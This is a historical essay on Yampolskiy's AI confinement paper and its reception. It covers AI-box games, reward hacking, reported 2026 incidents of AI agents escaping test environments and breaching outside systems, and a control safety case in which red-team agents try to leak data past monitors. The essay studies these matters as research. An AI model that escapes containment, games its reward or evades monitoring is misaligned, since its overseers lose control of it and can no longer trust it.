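Yampolskiy wrote the confinement paper alone, took its main idea from computer security, and published it in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which had no connection with the Institute. These facts make it seem the most independent of the five papers, but it was one of the replies to Chalmers's article on the singularity, which the journal had published in 2010. The replies filled much of the journal's 2012 volume, with Uziel Awret as guest editor. Yampolskiy's appeared in the same double issue as pieces by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the psychologist Susan Blackmore, Goertzel and Hanson.

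But in the first footnote of the article they were all answering, Chalmers writes that the Institute's request for a talk at its 2009 Singularity Summit prompted him to take the subject further. He thanks many people at that event for discussion, and Shulman and Vassar, both of the Institute, for comments on the paper, along with academics such as Marcus Hutter and Douglas Hofstadter.

Chalmers explained that the discussion since Good had taken place largely outside universities, in internet forums, popular books and "workshops organized by the independent Singularity Institute". One of his aims was "to help bring these themes to the attention of philosophers and scientists". Yampolskiy asked for the same thing a year later. In Chalmers's case, the Institute had helped to bring this about by inviting him, a well-known philosopher, to its conference.

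The confinement paper resulted indirectly from the Institute's invitation to Chalmers. Chalmers wrote an article, the journal collected replies to it, and Yampolskiy sent one. Without the invitation, Chalmers might have written later or not at all, and Yampolskiy would have had no leakproof singularity to answer. He might still have written about confinement, since he knew of the idea from Drexler and the forums, but he would have needed another title and probably another journal.

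Chalmers had been interested in these ideas since he was a student, and he first heard the word "singularity" in 1997, three years before the Institute existed. The invitation gave him a reason to return to the subject but did not determine his conclusions. He drew on Good, Vinge and his own work on consciousness as well as on Yudkowsky. He also used some of the Institute's material, most obviously the AI-box games, which he cited as evidence against confinement.

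Yampolskiy's answer to that evidence drew on Lampson's 1973 distinction between legitimate and covert channels, which neither Chalmers nor the Institute had turned into a protocol of safe questions. The Institute helped create the occasion for the confinement paper and raised the best-known objection that the paper had to meet, but there is no sign that it supplied the method.

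## What later researchers and historians made of the papers

Later AI researchers took up the confinement paper and the survey more than the other three. The research agendas and reviews of 2015 to 2018 are a better guide to the papers' influence than citation counts, because they show how other people used the papers. UofL News reports that Yampolskiy is among the top 2 percent of cited researchers in the world, but that ranking covers all his work, including the biometrics. A citation total also doesn't distinguish researchers who used a proposal from those who mentioned it in passing.

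### Who cited the papers, and for what

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit headed by the physicist Max Tegmark, published an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. About 8,600 people signed it. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) published the accompanying agenda as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Stuart Russell had co-written the standard AI textbook, and Daniel Dewey worked at the Future of Humanity Institute.

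"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" (2015), by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, cites only one work by Yampolskiy among its 85 references, his confinement paper "Leakproofing the Singularity" (2012). They write that it may be useful to create "containers" for AI systems if the problems of giving them the right goals and keeping them under control remain unsolved. Like Yampolskiy, they treat this as a security problem, and they expect that defending against attacks from inside a system will raise new questions for the security field. They do not discuss his idea of "safe questions".

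The Future of Life Institute also wrote a longer list of topics for its grant applicants, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*. About four of its pages cover containing AI, beginning with a citation of the confinement paper. One question is whether homomorphic encryption could stop an AI from exploiting the physical effects of its computation, which is close to Yampolskiy's suggestion to run an AI's modules under encryption. One proposed project would repeat Yudkowsky's AI-box games and record the strategies to study what changes a gatekeeper's mind. Other questions are more practical, such as how to make containment software that developers would want to use.

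James Babcock and János Kramár contributed to this list, and Kramár also had a large part in the first draft of Russell's agenda. In 2016 they wrote "The AGI Containment Problem" with Yampolskiy, and a set of guidelines followed in 2017. So the confinement paper started a small line of research, but its readers had ties to Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI. The grant list includes thanks to MIRI for its technical agenda, and to Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and Vassar for feedback.

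The grant list recommends the survey, along with a paper by Dewey, for its analysis of possible policies. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), a risk analysis that Seth Baum co-wrote, lists both the survey and the 2012 rewrite in its references.

The best evidence of how AI researchers saw the survey is Everitt, Lea and Hutter's *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), a paper at one of the field's main conferences. They cite the survey twice, first calling it an "extensive survey" of the earlier literature and adding that the field has grown significantly since, and later recommending it for further references on public policy. They do not discuss its ratings or its three categories of proposal.

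Instead they start from the problems that recur in several research agendas, such as giving an AI the right goals, making it accept correction and understanding its decisions. Effects on society are one item on this list, and they note that only the Future of Life Institute's agenda was broad enough to cover it. Sotala and Yampolskiy had made society one of the three parts of their scheme.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), by Everitt and colleagues, barely covers confinement. It mentions a sandbox once and credits the idea to an agenda from the University of California, Berkeley, which used it to protect the AI from outsiders. The reference list in the extended version includes Yudkowsky's page on the AI-box games and the 2017 guidelines, but not Yampolskiy's confinement paper. Marcus Hutter, the review's third author, probably knew of that paper, because his own reply to Chalmers appeared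 in the same double issue.

| Later work | Which of the five papers it cites | Purpose of the citation |
|---|---|---|
| *A survey of research questions* | Confinement paper, survey | Containers for AI; possible policies |
| Russell and colleagues | Confinement paper | Containers for AI |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | None | – |
| *A Model of Pathways* | Survey, 2012 rewrite | Sources for a risk model |
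| Everitt and colleagues | Survey | Earlier overview; policy references |

None of these lists includes the 2011 engineering paper or the Singularity Paradox paper. The survey had replaced the Singularity Paradox paper, so its absence is unsurprising. The absence of the engineering paper is more revealing, because it was the one that proposed a new discipline.

### The same problems in machine learning

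The row marked "None" in the table is the most important one. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues at Google, OpenAI and two Californian universities, is about accidents with machine learning systems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes it as a "commonly cited taxonomy" for the field. The 2016 paper's 170 references include two works by Yampolskiy, both later than the conference papers. One is a 2014 article on "wireheading", in which an agent tampers with its own reward. The other is the containment paper with Babcock and Kramár, which Amodei and colleagues cite for the idea of isolating an agent from its reward signal. Their sandbox is meant to protect the reward from the agent, which is a much narrower purpose than protecting humanity.

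Amodei and colleagues arrived at several of the same problems as the earlier papers. In one example, a cleaning robot that earns a reward whenever it sees no mess can collect the full reward by closing its eyes. They call this "reward hacking", and it has the same structure as Yampolskiy's machine that makes all people happy by drugging them, since both machines satisfy the formula but defeat its purpose. Amodei and colleagues also consider capping the reward, which resembles the easily satisfied goals that Sotala and Yampolskiy listed among motivational weaknesses. A cap discourages risky schemes with enormous rewards, but it doesn't stop the robot from closing its eyes, because the robot can still reach the cap without cleaning.

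Mainstream AI researchers identified this problem independently of Yampolskiy. Russell and colleagues take an example from the 2010 edition of Russell's textbook, published a year before Yampolskiy spoke in Thessaloniki. A robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again and again. The remedy is to ask for a clean floor instead of a quantity of dirt.

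Amodei and colleagues added a way to do experiments. To study unwanted side effects, they propose a simulated room in which an agent has to move a block past vases it has not been told to avoid. The researcher changes the layout every time to check that the agent has learned to be careful in general and has not memorised one room. Yampolskiy had predicted in 2011 that scientists would begin experiments once they had respectable places to publish. The experiments began when there were learning systems that misbehaved in measurable ways, a condition his prediction did not include.

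Amodei and colleagues place FHI and MIRI in a "Futurist Community" and describe MIRI's work as more philosophical than their own, a complaint Yampolskiy had already made about machine ethics. They do not mention his proposal for safety engineering, although their paper is closer to what he had asked for than any of his own work.

Yampolskiy's grand challenge was received similarly. Russell and colleagues include the verification of systems that improve themselves "possibly many times in succession" among their long-term priorities. They cite Good and Vinge for the idea, and a MIRI report and a paper by the mathematician Nik Weaver for the logical obstacle. Overall, they cite eight works by MIRI's researchers and one by Yampolskiy. MIRI had published mathematics on this question that others could build on, whereas Yampolskiy had asked for a solution.

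MIRI itself moved toward machine learning. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced its first technical agenda, which came with six supporting papers on subjects such as decision theory and reliable reasoning for self-improving agents. In *New paper* (2016), MIRI said it would spend about half its time on a second agenda, about learning systems. The first agenda, by Soares and Fallenstein, reappeared in 2017 as *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, in the Springer volume that Yampolskiy co-edited. By then he was helping to publish MIRI's work, but this is no evidence about his position in 2011.

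### Did Yampolskiy coin "AI safety"?

In UofL News' *Heading off catastrophe* (2025), the University of Louisville repeated its claim that Yampolskiy "literally coined" the term "AI safety". The 2011 engineering paper supports a narrower claim. In it he proposes "a new field I term artificial intelligence (AI) safety engineering", so he clearly meant to name that field. Two sentences later, he writes that keeping an AI in sealed hardware is a common theme in "AI safety research", and traces the theme back to Drexler's 1986 book. He does not define or introduce the shorter phrase. He expected readers to understand it, and he applied it to work that other people had already done.

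Others were using similar words. In August 2011, two months before the Thessaloniki conference, Shulman and Salamon of the Institute gave a talk called "Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique". Weld and Etzioni had asked in 1994 how to make software agents safe. Neither is an earlier use of the exact phrase "AI safety", so neither disproves the university's statement. But people had long spoken of road safety and reactor safety, and anyone worried about AI could have put the two words together. The university offers no evidence that nobody did so before Yampolskiy, which it would need to show that he was first.

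The name he did coin, "AI safety engineering", caught on less. Everitt and colleagues write about "AGI safety", and Amodei and colleagues about "AI safety".

In the 2024 interview Yampolskiy also recalled that there was "no funding, no journals and no conferences on this stuff". This is true if he meant journals and conferences devoted to AI safety. But the Institute had donors, and the AGI conferences had published Omohundro's paper on the drives of AI systems in 2008.

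### Where the histories place the papers

Recent accounts of the field's origins mostly name other people. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), AI safety began with philosophers like Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then turned their concerns into a technical agenda. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) also traces the field's ideas about AGI to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) describes Yudkowsky and the mathematician Norbert Wiener as pioneers whose warnings received little attention from researchers.

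A short history can reasonably leave out Yampolskiy, since Yudkowsky wrote earlier and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) had far more readers. But anyone who goes straight from Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter to the machine learning agenda of 2016 will miss the period in which a few academics tried to make the subject respectable, and will probably underestimate how long that took.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres give a more critical history in "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024). As *Whose Safety?* (2026) summarises it, they connect AI safety to a second wave of eugenics through seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. The first four involve using technology to remake humanity or spread intelligence. Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong, and the last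 two concern how to do the most good, including for people in the far future.

Much in Yampolskiy's papers fits this account. Two have "singularity" in their titles, and more than half the references in the Singularity Paradox paper are to futurists, AGI researchers and the two institutes. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and Goertzel, the most frequently listed name in the survey's references, wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*. Yampolskiy (2016) says in a footnote that one of his papers draws partly on his own LessWrong comments. The closest link to eugenics is the survey's discussion of enhancing humans to keep up with machines.

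The account describes Yampolskiy's reading better than his opinions. He feared that merging with machines would cost people their humanity, and he wanted machines to be "inferior by design", a position few cosmists would accept. Sotala and Yampolskiy discussed enhancement as a defence against AGI, but did not propose controlling who has children. The history of an idea also can't show whether it is correct, since a confined program can leak data through a covert channel whatever the politics of the person who points this out.

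Other writers connect AI safety to older technical fields. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) calls the view that it continues safety engineering "The Engineering Conception", and Yampolskiy's 2011 title is an early and unusually direct statement of that view. The view has predecessors in earlier research. Russell and colleagues cite Weld and Etzioni's paper and Diana Gordon's work on agents that learn, and Amodei and colleagues praise the researchers who formally verified the collision avoidance system for American aircraft.

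There are two good objections to the engineering account. The first, from *What Is AI Safety?*, is that it excludes some projects that aim to reduce harm from AI but are not engineering. The second is technical. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), software safety engineers rely on people having explicitly programmed the structure that controls a system, whereas a modern AI system learns that structure and stores it in numbers that people can't interpret. The engineering account also fits the 2011 paper poorly, since that paper borrowed the name of safety engineering but none of its methods. It fits the confinement paper much better, because the argument there relies on Lampson's channels.

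### Outside review since 2011

Yampolskiy wanted boards of experts to examine AI research before it began and to stop work that might lead to AGI. Seven years later, Everitt and colleagues wrote that "public policy on AGI does not exist". Some of the researchers they reviewed wanted a global regulator. Baum worried that researchers might look for ways around outsiders' rules, and he preferred to encourage them to want safe AI.

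Meanwhile, the leading developers published their own frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. *Whose Safety?* describes these as coming from "internal design rather than democratic deliberation or community consultation". Outsiders gained a larger role in 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, by then the head of the AI company Anthropic, committed the company to accepting embedded third-party evaluators. The same month, six companies signed a White House accord that provides for an outside auditor, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

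The accord is voluntary, and auditors who check a company's controls have much less power than a board that can refuse permission. The accord does cover private companies, which Yampolskiy's boards could not, but nobody has settled how to distinguish research that leads to AGI from ordinary progress.

Yampolskiy now wants more than review. In the 2024 interview he said that eight billion people were part of an experiment to which they could not meaningfully consent, because nobody understood what they would be consenting to. This takes his earlier comparison with medical research further. A medical board can approve a risky trial if the subjects understand the risk and agree to it, but if nobody can understand the risk, no board could approve the research, however careful the researchers were. He therefore called for a halt to superintelligence until someone could prove that a safety mechanism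 works at any level of intelligence. He even recommended "pointless government red tape", since it would slow the companies down.

### Confinement since 2012

Confinement became a practical problem in 2026, when developers reported that AI systems had got out of their test environments. OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that a group of its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, that July. Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

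By Yampolskiy's definition these were escapes, since the systems exchanged information with the outside world without permission. But they are poor evidence about his own scheme, because nobody had limited these systems to one-bit answers. The testers had asked them to break into computers and had given them tools for doing it, and Anthropic said that it had misconfigured its tests. The incidents do bear on an assumption behind every AI box, that the people in charge will build it properly. Vinge and Yudkowsky had worried about confining a superhuman intelligence, but here an ordinary human mistake was enough to allow an escape.

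Researchers now include containment in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (2025), by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, shows how a company might argue that an AI agent working inside it will not leak sensitive information. One team builds versions of the agent that try to smuggle data out of a copy of the real workplace, and another team tries to stop them. The company then estimates the risk in actual use from how often the leaks succeed.

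This produces the kind of number the 2011 engineering paper lacked. Suppose the monitors miss one attempted leak in a hundred. If the company keeps the agent running after alarms and the agent tries ten times, the chance that at least one leak succeeds is about 10 percent. If the company shuts the agent down at the first alarm, the chance is 1 percent. How people respond to an alarm can therefore matter as much as how good the monitors are.

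The estimate holds only if the red team is at least as good at leaking data as the real agent. People cannot guarantee that for a superintelligence, so this kind of safety case is a stopgap, as Yampolskiy and Fox had said of confinement. It lets the agent do far more useful work than Yampolskiy's scheme would, but it depends on detecting misbehaviour, whereas his scheme limits every answer to a bit.

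By 2025, according to UofL News, Yampolskiy had gone beyond the unintelligent supervising programs of the confinement paper and explored using several separate AI systems to control an AGI's inputs and outputs.
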